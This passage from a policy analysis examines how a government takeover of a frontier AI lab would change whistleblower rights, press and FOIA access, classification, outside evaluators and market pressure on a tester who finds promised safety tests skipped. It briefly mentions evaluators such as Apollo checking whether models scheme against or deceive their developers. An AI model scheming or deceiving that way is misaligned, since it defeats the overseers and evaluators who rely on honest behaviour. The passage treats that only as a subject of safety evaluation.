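The First Amendment restricts only the government, so a private lab doesn't violate it by firing the tester for writing to a newspaper. Public employees have some protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher for a letter to a local paper about school spending. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher and told courts to weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on public matters against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. A takeover could therefore give the tester a constitutional right she lacked as a private employee.

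*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed much of that right for people who raise concerns at work. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his supervisors saying that a police officer's statement supporting a search warrant contained serious errors. He said they later punished him for it. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 because he had written the memo as part of his job, not as a citizen.

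Under this rule, a safety tester's official report that the cyberattack test is missing would have no constitutional protection, while, perversely, her unclassified newspaper article might have some. The Whistleblower Protection Act partly corrects this by covering reports to supervisors, subject to the stricter rule for investigators.

The constitutional right is also hard to enforce. *Bush v. Lucas* (1983) concerned an engineer whom NASA demoted after he publicly criticised the centre where he worked. The Supreme Court would not let him sue his boss for damages under the First Amendment, because Congress had already set up civil-service appeals. Those appeals had restored his job and back pay, but a tester who used them today would still have to go to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

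### Is a broken pledge still a reportable wrong?

The tester may have every right to report wrongdoing, yet skipping a test may not be illegal. At the private lab, SB 53 solves this problem by making it illegal for a large developer to depart from its own framework. That duty almost certainly does not bind a federal agency, so after the takeover, skipping a promised test would no longer violate any law.

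The agency could restore the link by adopting the pledge as its own rule. The Merit Systems Protection Board has treated some internal agency policies as "rules", so even a mandatory testing manual might be enough, though a press release repeating the old promise almost certainly would not be.

Without such a rule, the tester would have to argue that the release was a substantial and specific danger. The act protects a complaint about a lawful policy choice only if the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals such a danger or another wrong listed in the act. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The tester would also lack evidence on these points because the agency never ran the test that would have provided it. Her case would be stronger if the previous model had almost reached the lab's danger threshold and the new one was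 clearly more capable.

The same gap affects a tester who refuses to sign off on the release. The act protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, but not those who refuse an order that would only require them to break a promise.

### What the tester can do under each form

| Form of the lab | Main protection | Who decides a retaliation claim | Can she report the missing test as a violation? |
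|---|---|---|---|
| Private lab today | SB 53 and securities laws | State courts; Labor Department or federal courts | Yes, if the published framework promised it |
| Executive agency | Whistleblower Protection Act | Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board | Only if a federal rule required the test |
| Intelligence unit | Separate intelligence law | The agency and inspectors general | Only if a federal rule required the test |
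| Government corporation | Part of the Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress lists the corporation | Special Counsel, then the board | Only if a rule or the charter required the test |
| Government-controlled company | SB 53, and securities laws while it files with the SEC | As today, though a conservator might resist state law | Usually yes |
| Private company with a minority government stake | As today | As today | As today |
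| Private company under government orders | As today, plus contractor statutes if it has a federal contract | As today, plus an inspector general and then a jury | Yes, unless a federal order or contract overrides the framework |

The tester is safest at a private lab with a minority government stake or an ordinary federal contract. She can report that the lab broke its safety framework to California's attorney general, who still has the power to act.

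In an ordinary civilian agency, an employee could speak to more people than she can today, including journalists, but she should report a danger rather than a broken promise. If her managers punished her, she would depend on two bodies that the president can probably control, and she might wait years for a decision. California's attorney general could read her report but could not enforce SB 53 against the agency.

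She would have the least protection in an intelligence unit. She could not safely tell the public, she would have no independent board to hear her case, and her agency could end her career by withdrawing her clearance. She could still warn an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, but whether anyone then ran the test would depend on them.

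## Step 7: Ask what the press and outside evaluators can still find out

So far nobody has disputed that the example lab skipped its tests. Suppose instead that the lab has said nothing and outsiders have to find out for themselves. A takeover would let the government classify the lab's records, which a private company cannot do, but the government may also have to give some of them to anyone who asks.

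### What reporting has changed so far

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreements that OpenAI used to silence departing employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo (Step 6). Sam Altman apologised the next day. Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on the leadership's claim not to have known about the terms. On May 23, six days after the first report, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not hold them to the agreements. However, OpenAI gave up little by dropping the terms, and Piper depended on former employees who were willing to share documents.

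Reporters do not need a leak to notice that a developer has failed to publish a document it promised to make public. In late March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which it called experimental, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made at the White House and at an international summit. Google published a short report about a week after the article and a fuller one later. In an open letter that August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Fortune, 2025).

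Other cases began with companies' own documents. In *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Drew used company documents to report that Elon Musk's xAI had violated its safety policy soon after publishing it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied.

This kind of reporting would be much harder at a federal agency. The agency would almost certainly fall outside SB 53 (Step 3), so it would not have to publish a safety framework or a summary of its risk assessments. Reporters could compare the release only with the developer's old promise.

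### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators can see far more than a reporter can, but the companies control part of what the evaluators publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

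METR had already shown that it would criticise Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no".

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and its agreement let it disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Even with the redactions, the report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation.

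OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks.

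Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release (Step 5).

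*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' view that outside assessors' access falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and none could read internal messages. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

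An evaluator with METR's access would have a good chance of discovering the example lab's missing tests, and the lab would struggle to argue that a missing test was a trade secret. An evaluator with Transluce's access might never notice, because Transluce assesses how OpenAI checks for behaviour such as deception, not whether the company tested for biological weapons.

### How a takeover brings records within reach of classification

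A private lab protects its secrets mainly through contracts and trade-secret law. The government usually cannot classify them. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also concern a subject the order lists, and an official must conclude that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

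The listed subjects include weapons of mass destruction and scientific or technological matters related to national security. The example lab's tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks easily fit these subjects. The main obstacle to classifying the tests is the lab's private ownership, which a takeover by an agency would end. Officials could then classify the lab's old test records as well as new ones.

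Nuclear weapons designs are one of a few exceptions for private information. They are secret by law even if a private citizen works them out. In 1979 the government used that law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. Congress has not passed a comparable law for AI.

The order also forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law or an administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. That should stop them from classifying the fact that nobody ran a promised test. But officials could argue that a list of missing tests would show foreign hackers which weaknesses the government had not examined, and judges rarely overrule such claims.

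Whether other forms of takeover allow classification depends on who owns the records:

- A 10% stake gives the government shares, not the company's files, so it would not be enough.
- Under a government contract or order, officials could classify work that the lab did for the government, but not its separate commercial work.
- A majority stake is less clear, because the company would still own its records while the government could choose the people who control them.
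- A conservator could have a much stronger claim. The 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gives their conservator title to the companies' books and records, and Congress could use the same wording for AI.

### The risk to sources

An employee of a private lab who talks to a reporter mainly risks her job and a lawsuit. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 and accused them of violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who were investigating the attack on Hugging Face. In an open letter, the three disputed the allegations and warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

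If the records were classified, a source who leaked them could go to prison. Reality Winner, who worked for an intelligence contractor, sent a news site a secret report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. In 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months under the Espionage Act.

Reporters are safer than their sources. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But investigators can look for a reporter's sources. In January 2026 the FBI searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, while investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents. A lab employee thinking of calling a journalist would surely take that search into account.

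Employees would still face limits on writing about the lab after they left. People who receive access to classified information sign agreements, and many must submit later writing to the government for review. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made him give up all his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim in the case that it contained classified information. The Vox reporting depended on former employees, whose counterparts at a classified lab would need permission before publishing anything about its work.

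None of this applies to unclassified facts at an ordinary civilian agency. Staff there may have more legal freedom to speak to reporters than private employees do, as the air marshal's case in Step 6 showed.

### What would happen to the evaluators

The evaluators' agreements are contracts with companies, and they might not bind an agency that takes over the models. If a department took over OpenAI's models and staff but not its contracts, Transluce would still have a right to examine OpenAI, but OpenAI would no longer have any models to examine.

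Even if the agency inherited the contract, it could end the evaluator's access and pay damages for the breach. A court could normally award the evaluator money but not order the government to honor the contract (see Step 4). OpenAI is not paying Transluce, so Transluce would have very little financial loss to claim.

Evaluators could not rely on the Constitution either. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a television station wanted to film inside a California jail after an inmate's suicide. The Supreme Court held that the press has no constitutional right to government information or to enter places closed to the public.

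An agency might choose to keep the evaluators, but they would need security clearances for classified work. The agency could revoke those clearances, and its officials would review the evaluators' reports before publication. Anthropic can currently redact only material that fits categories it agreed to in advance, and METR can say when evidence is missing. A classification officer could probably forbid METR from disclosing that anything was missing.

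Anyone could still test a model that the agency offered to the public. A university team might show that the example lab's model could break into a hospital network. That would reveal the danger, but not whether the lab had looked for it before release.

### What the Freedom of Information Act covers

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The act doesn't cover private companies, so a reporter who asks Anthropic for its internal test results today has no legal right to them.

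The Freedom of Information Act covers executive departments, military departments, government corporations and "government controlled" corporations. An executive agency running the lab would clearly have to comply, and so would most government corporations. But Congress can set different rules in a corporation's charter. Amtrak, for example, is covered only in years when it receives a federal subsidy. The Postal Service can withhold commercial information that a well-run business would not disclose, and a similar exemption would help a government lab that sells chatbot subscriptions keep such information private.

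A Delaware company in which the Treasury held 60% of the shares for a few years would probably not count as "government controlled" under the act. The D.C. Circuit applied the act to Freddie Mac in *Rocap v. Indiek* (1976), but Freddie Mac then had a federal charter and a board made up entirely of presidential appointees.

Requesters can also ask the agency that oversees a company, but this often fails. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study that had linked a diabetes drug to deaths from heart disease. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records because the government had not obtained them from the private researchers, though it had the right to. Likewise, a government contract that let officials inspect the example lab's test results would not by itself let the public see them.

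### Why Fannie Mae's records were out of reach

*Judicial Watch v. FHFA* (2011) raised the same issue for a company in conservatorship. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that often sues for government records, asked the Federal Housing Finance Agency for Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's records of their political donations. It argued that these were now agency records because the agency, as conservator, had legal custody of the companies' files.

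The D.C. Circuit disagreed because nobody at the agency had read the documents or relied on them. The act is meant to show the public how government makes its decisions, and the court reasoned that papers no official had used could not do that.

If the example lab were in conservatorship, the ruling would give officials a reason not to look at its safety tests. A summary that the conservator read before approving the release would probably become an agency record. If the conservator instead let the lab's managers decide and never opened the file, the public could not get it. The government might then own the records for the purpose of classifying them, while the public had no right to request them.

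### What an agency can withhold

The act has nine exemptions, and three of them matter most here. The first protects properly classified information.

Another exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but only if the agency obtained it from a "person", which excludes the federal government. It could therefore protect test results the lab produced as a private company, but not results government staff produced after the takeover. The Supreme Court has recognised some separate protection for the government's own commercial information, mainly while disclosure would harm the government in a transaction.

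The exemption for internal deliberation could cause the most trouble. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), an environmental group asked for drafts in which wildlife officials had concluded that a proposed rule on power-station cooling systems would endanger protected species. The rule changed, and the officials never adopted them. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the agencies could keep the drafts secret. By the same reasoning, an AI agency could withhold a draft report in which its staff called its model dangerous, if they did not do so in the final version.

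This exemption protects opinions and advice more than facts or final decisions. The memo in which the lab's director approved the release would therefore be a better target than the arguments that came before it, unless the memo was classified.

Under the act, people can request records but not answers to questions, so if a test were skipped, there would be no results to request. A reporter could still ask for all results of the cyberattack test on a named model. If the agency replied that it had searched and found none, the reporter could publish that reply.

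Intelligence agencies can refuse even to say whether records exist. In the 1970s the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. Courts have accepted such replies ever since when the existence of the records is itself a secret exempt from disclosure.

### A civilian lab and a military one

At a civilian lab that sells its model to the public, outsiders could gain more than they lose from a takeover if officials classify little. The public would gain a right to request records that no private lab has to release, and staff doing unclassified work could speak to the press. But outsiders would lose SB 53's regular disclosures and perhaps the evaluators.

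The main weakness of records requests is delay. An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request, but federal agencies had a backlog of more than 200,000 requests at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The Associated Press once spent 14 months trying to get the results of a NASA survey that asked thousands of pilots about safety problems such as near-collisions. NASA refused, partly because the data could damage public confidence in airlines. After the AP reported the refusal in October 2007, Congress held a hearing, and NASA released part of the data on New Year's Eve. An AI model could be obsolete by the time a similar dispute ended.

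At a military or intelligence lab, the public would lose far more than it gained. The act would still apply, but most of the important records would probably be classified and therefore exempt. A separate law lets the National Security Agency withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not. Evaluators would need the lab's permission to publish, and sources would risk prison. The families of the men killed in the B-29 crash described in Step 4 waited about half a century to learn about the missing heat shields.

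### Would the missing tests become known?

| Form after the takeover | Can officials classify the test records? | Can the public request them? | Would the missing tests come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | Yes, on national security grounds | Yes, with exemptions | Probably, but perhaps years later |
| Military or intelligence agency | Yes | Rarely with success | Probably not for decades, unless someone leaks |
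| Government corporation | Yes, on the same grounds | Usually, but the charter could limit this | Probably, but perhaps years later |
| Company with a government majority | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably, because state disclosure laws still apply |
| Company in conservatorship | Probably, if the conservator owns the records | Only those that officials used | Uncertain |
| Private company with a minority government stake | No | No | Probably, much as today |
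| Private company under government orders | Only for government work | Only those that an agency obtained | Probably for a commercial model, but not for a classified one |

These answers assume the example lab releases its model to the public. If it gave the same untested model only to soldiers or spies, outsiders might not know the model existed, so they wouldn't think to ask for its test results.

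## Step 8: Ask whether commercial reputation still matters

Once the missing tests become known, the example lab could lose money even if no court or regulator acts. Customers could cancel, investors could sell their shares, and staff could resign. Insurers and lenders could charge more or refuse to deal with the lab. A private lab cannot survive for long without these groups, but a government may be able to run one without most of them.

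### How customers reacted to the Pentagon deals

The best-measured case concerns military work rather than missing tests. On February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not drop its last two limits (Step 1), and OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT for classified work instead. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% the next day, compared with an average daily rise of 9% over the previous month. One-star reviews rose 775%. Claude's American downloads grew 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, and on March 2 they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

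The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level, and its worldwide total rose 3% on March 2. Its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. The dispute also doesn't explain all of Claude's rise to first place in Apple's US app store. Claude was 124th in late January and had already climbed about 100 places by February 22, two days before the Pentagon's ultimatum.

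Lee's figures stop on March 3, so they cannot show whether the people who left ChatGPT stayed away. Later losses are also hard to attribute to the boycott, because ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to data reported by Fortune (2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts 10 million weekly users at about 1% of ChatGPT's total and calls the boycott "a rounding error" for OpenAI.

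*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes a more favourable view of the surge, suggesting that Anthropic's mission and its market may fit together better than critics had assumed. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz links to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Some customers will switch within a day over a company's values, but more probably choose on quality. A missing test for automated AI research would also attract less attention than a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

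Business customers give AI agents access to their own systems, so they may care more about the tests. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects safety failures to affect investors partly because these customers would lose trust.

### What investors, insurers and lenders could cost the lab

Investors can react much faster than a court. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, Boeing's shares fell about 11% in two trading days, which cost its owners more than $25 billion. The SEC's $200 million penalty (Step 5) came three years later.

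If the example lab were worth $1.75 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price would cost its owners $17.5 billion, about 17,500 times the maximum state fine for a first violation (about $1 million; see Step 3). *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a somewhat lower target of $1.4 trillion for Anthropic's listing. This comparison illustrates scale and does not predict how the market would react. Share prices often move by 1% in a day for no obvious reason, and Boeing's fall followed two crashes that killed 346 people.

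Investors may not care if a developer weakens a pledge. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth $380 billion when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and $965 billion by late May. Other things could explain the rise, but dropping the commitment evidently didn't scare investors away.

Criticism did not stop Anthropic from going public either. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced on November 18 that the group had joined a coalition challenging Anthropic's safety branding. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) describes a $1 trillion company that is losing allies who helped build it.

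Investors lose money only on harm the company has to pay for. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic told investors far more about the risks to them than about the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic warned investors that a severe safety incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customer trust, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The website The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for such warnings, so they deserve more weight than an executive's remarks. But companies also list remote risks to protect themselves from shareholder suits (Step 5), so a warning does not mean the company considers the risk likely.

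Insurers could in principle refuse to cover a lab that skips its tests, much as they can refuse to cover a factory without sprinklers. But the possible loss may be too large to insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophic incident. An insurer that does not cover the worst outcome has little reason to check whether the lab has tried to prevent it. When nuclear power faced a similar shortage of insurance in 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of government cover for each accident. A similar law for AI would weaken insurers' influence over labs even without a government takeover.

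Obligations to lenders and suppliers could make a loss of customers much more serious. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and that some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Its customers can cut their spending fairly quickly. If the company then missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements too, and might have to repay debt early. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which is a large cushion against this.

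### Staff who leave over safety

Senior OpenAI employees left over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

Anthropic has since had a similar departure. In September 2026, a researcher who had joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety quit and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, backed the researcher's comments. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the risk from current models low. The resignation embarrassed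 Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares, but the sale still went ahead.

Staff do not always use this power for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman (Step 5), more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many held equity in the company, so they had financial reasons to want him back as well as personal loyalty.

### When the Treasury covers the losses

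A takeover could weaken the financial pressure on the lab without changing anyone's opinion of it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai explained how in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must cover its costs from its own income or close. Kornai saw that socialist governments kept rescuing loss-making state-owned firms through subsidies, tax relief or cheap credit, and he called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expect a rescue have less reason to keep customers happy.

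Suppose news of the missing tests cost the example lab $5 billion in annual sales. A private lab would have to cut spending, use its savings or raise money from investors who also knew about the missing tests. A government lab could ask Congress for the money, which would be less than 0.1% of annual federal spending.

In the 1960s, the economist Albert Hirschman saw Nigeria's state railway lose freight to lorries but hardly improve, because public money covered its deficits (*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, 1970). The customers who cared most about good service left first, so fewer people remained to complain. A government AI lab could similarly lose its most safety-conscious customers and become less careful as a result.

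Lost sales would affect the lab least if an executive agency ran it. Unless Congress decides otherwise, agencies must deposit the money they receive in the Treasury, so a fall in sales might not reduce the lab's budget. The agency would also have no shareholders, and the federal government generally bears its own losses instead of buying liability insurance.

Government corporations vary more. Amtrak has always needed federal subsidies. The Tennessee Valley Authority covers its costs by selling electricity, and the Treasury does not guarantee its bonds, so its managers have to take lost income more seriously.

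Private investors and lenders may remain in a government-controlled company but pay more attention to the government than to the company's conduct. The Treasury put about $190 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after they entered conservatorship. Investors kept buying the companies' debt largely because they trusted the Treasury to support it. If the Treasury supported the example lab in the same way, lenders would have little reason to ask about the tests.

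A government that plans to buy the lab could gain from a scandal. In Porcaro's simple model of a seizure, the government pays shareholders the market price. If the missing tests cut that price by 1% beforehand, and the courts accepted the lower price as fair, the government would save $17.5 billion. Once the government owned every share, the lab would no longer have a market share price that a scandal could lower.

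Commercial reputation could also lose some of its force while the lab is still private. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes a hypothetical "bailout trap" in which government pressure drives away staff and investors until the lab can't pay for the computing it has ordered. Its failure would hurt the wider economy, so the government guarantees its debts and takes board seats in return. Managers who expected such a rescue would worry less about the lab's reputation.

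### When customers cannot leave

Customers can punish a lab only if they can go elsewhere. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together held more than 91% of the chatbot market in early 2026, according to Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026). If the government took over one of the three developers, its customers could switch to the other two. Some would probably leave because of the takeover itself, since the people who deleted ChatGPT in February were objecting to OpenAI's work for the Pentagon.

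If the government merged all three developers into a national lab, unhappy customers would have to choose a much smaller rival, use a foreign model or do without. A public monopoly can leave its customers little choice. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, depends on its customers' money, but most households in its region cannot buy electricity from anyone else.

Military users have even less freedom to leave. Soldiers do not choose which model they use, and the officials who do may be the same ones who wanted it quickly. Those officials would still reject a model that performed badly in the field, but they have less reason to reject one that might help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because that danger does not make the model less useful to them.

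A typical lab that switched to military work would lose nearly all of its customers. Government contracts account for less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Once the lab's model was no longer for sale, commercial customers could not enforce a safety pledge by threatening to stop buying it.

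### Why staff could become more powerful

A lab that no longer needs customers or investors still needs people who know how to build its models. The government can seize computers and model weights, but it cannot force researchers to stay or to work hard. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. In jhallard's scenario, senior safety researchers leave first, and the reorganisations that follow slow the whole company.

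Some employees would leave for reasons unrelated to safety, such as pay. The government caps most civil-service salaries at about $200,000 a year, while jhallard notes that Meta has offered top AI researchers tens of millions of dollars. Officials could therefore mistake a resignation over missing tests for one over pay.

Secret work makes leaving harder and less effective. A researcher with a security clearance cannot tell a new employer about classified work, and few employers can use that experience. Foreign nationals generally cannot get clearances, so many would have to leave classified projects whatever they thought about safety.

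The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own atomic bomb programme. He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason, and the work continued without him. A tester who resigned from a classified AI lab might have just as little effect.

Automation could also reduce the power of staff. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Resignations do less harm to a lab that needs fewer people, so a government might get more control over a lab by waiting a few years to take it over than by doing so now.

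### Would losing the market make the lab safer?

Commercial pressure can also discourage caution. Anthropic warned investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps build better AI. A government lab that didn't need to win customers could spend longer on testing. If commercial pressure is the main reason labs cut corners on safety, a takeover could do more for safety than all the enforcement levers it removed.

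However, a company under commercial pressure can still be cautious. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later, soon after its listing, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's account of hiring suggests that a reputation for safety also attracts recruits.

Governments can also be under pressure to move quickly. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather could damage its seals, and all seven people on board died. NASA did not need customers to survive, but a presidential commission found that the ambitious launch schedule it had committed to had put it under relentless pressure to fly more often. A government AI lab could face the same pressure from a military deadline or competition with China.

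The argument for removing market pressure is therefore strongest if the government controls every American frontier lab and does not fear a foreign rival. If it takes over only the example lab, the other companies will keep releasing models, and officials will probably want their lab to keep up.

### Which reactions could still hurt the example lab

The table assumes that the missing tests become public.

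| Form after the takeover | Customers | Investors, insurers and lenders | Staff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Can leave if the lab still sells to the public, but its budget may not suffer | No longer matter | Can resign, but classified work limits where they can go | Mostly lapses; only staff have much power |
| Government corporation | Matter if it has competitors and must pay its own way | Bondholders matter only if they do not expect a rescue | Can resign | Much weaker, but the charter could preserve some of it |
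| Government-controlled company | Can leave as before, unless the lab becomes a monopoly | Matter less if they expect the Treasury to cover losses | Can resign, and may object to the takeover itself | Survives in a weaker form |
| Private company with a minority government stake | Can leave as before | Matter much as before | Can resign as before | Survives almost intact |
| Private company under government orders | Can leave, but the lab may not be free to change course | Matter, but cannot cancel an order | Can resign, and could delay the work by leaving | Survives for commercial models, but barely for classified ones |

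## Step 9: Count the checks on government that replace them, and write the missing ones into law

A takeover would also put the example lab under checks that no private company faces. Voters could remove the president who controls it, Congress could question its managers and cut its budget, and federal auditors could read its files. But these checks can replace the lost levers only if they can make the lab run the three missing tests or penalize someone for skipping them.

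### The case that a government lab is more accountable

Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the government to build and run its own AI systems alongside regulated private companies. This stops short of a takeover, but their argument about accountability applies to both. They expect a public lab to face more oversight from Congress, the courts and the media than Silicon Valley does. They also think officials should encounter a dangerously capable model first, because companies have a commercial reason to release it without enough testing.

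The Postal Service, a government body that runs like a business, gives this argument some support. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Business or Public Service* (2024) notes that several public bodies oversee the Postal Service and inform public debate about it, while private companies generally keep such discussions internal.

Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the government has abused its power, for example by spying on civil rights leaders, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. They don't resolve the tension between relying on media scrutiny to hold officials to account and keeping the most dangerous systems in closed, classified facilities, where reporters would learn very little (Step 7).

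In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) doubts that a nationalised project would necessarily stay under democratic control. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the United States was building an atomic bomb, and they knew few details. Vice President Harry Truman did not find out until he became president. Bostrom prefers government-regulated companies with shareholders around the world, partly because the company and the government could check each other.

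The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both full government ownership and partial stakes. Its main objection is that political decisions would replace competition, and it prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. That approach would at least keep the regulator separate from the lab.

### Elections and Congress

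Elections are a poor way to enforce a testing promise. Voters choose a president every four years and have to weigh the economy, wars and much else. They also cannot punish a president for a release they have never heard of.

Congress can be much more precise. A committee could call the lab's director to a hearing within days and ask who decided to skip the cyberattack test. But if the director refused to answer, a subpoena might not help much. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, who did not testify until June 2021. The example lab could release several more models in that time.

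Congress's strongest power is over money. It could forbid the lab from spending anything on releasing a model until the tests were complete. But a lab that earned its own income might get around a carelessly worded ban. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off military aid to rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff secretly supported them with money from foreign donors and from arms sales to Iran.

These powers also depend on a majority that wants to use them. Members of the president's party may not want to embarrass a lab that the president runs, and members of both parties may want its data centres in their districts.

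### Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog with a right to see the agency's records. An inspector general could therefore discover the missing tests without a leak, even at a secretive lab. In 2007, for example, the Justice Department's inspector general revealed that the FBI had misused secret demands for people's phone and financial records. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head of the agency must send the report to Congress within seven days.

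An inspector general can only recommend that the lab run the tests. The heads of several departments, including Defense, can also stop an investigation on national security grounds, but they must explain the decision to Congress.

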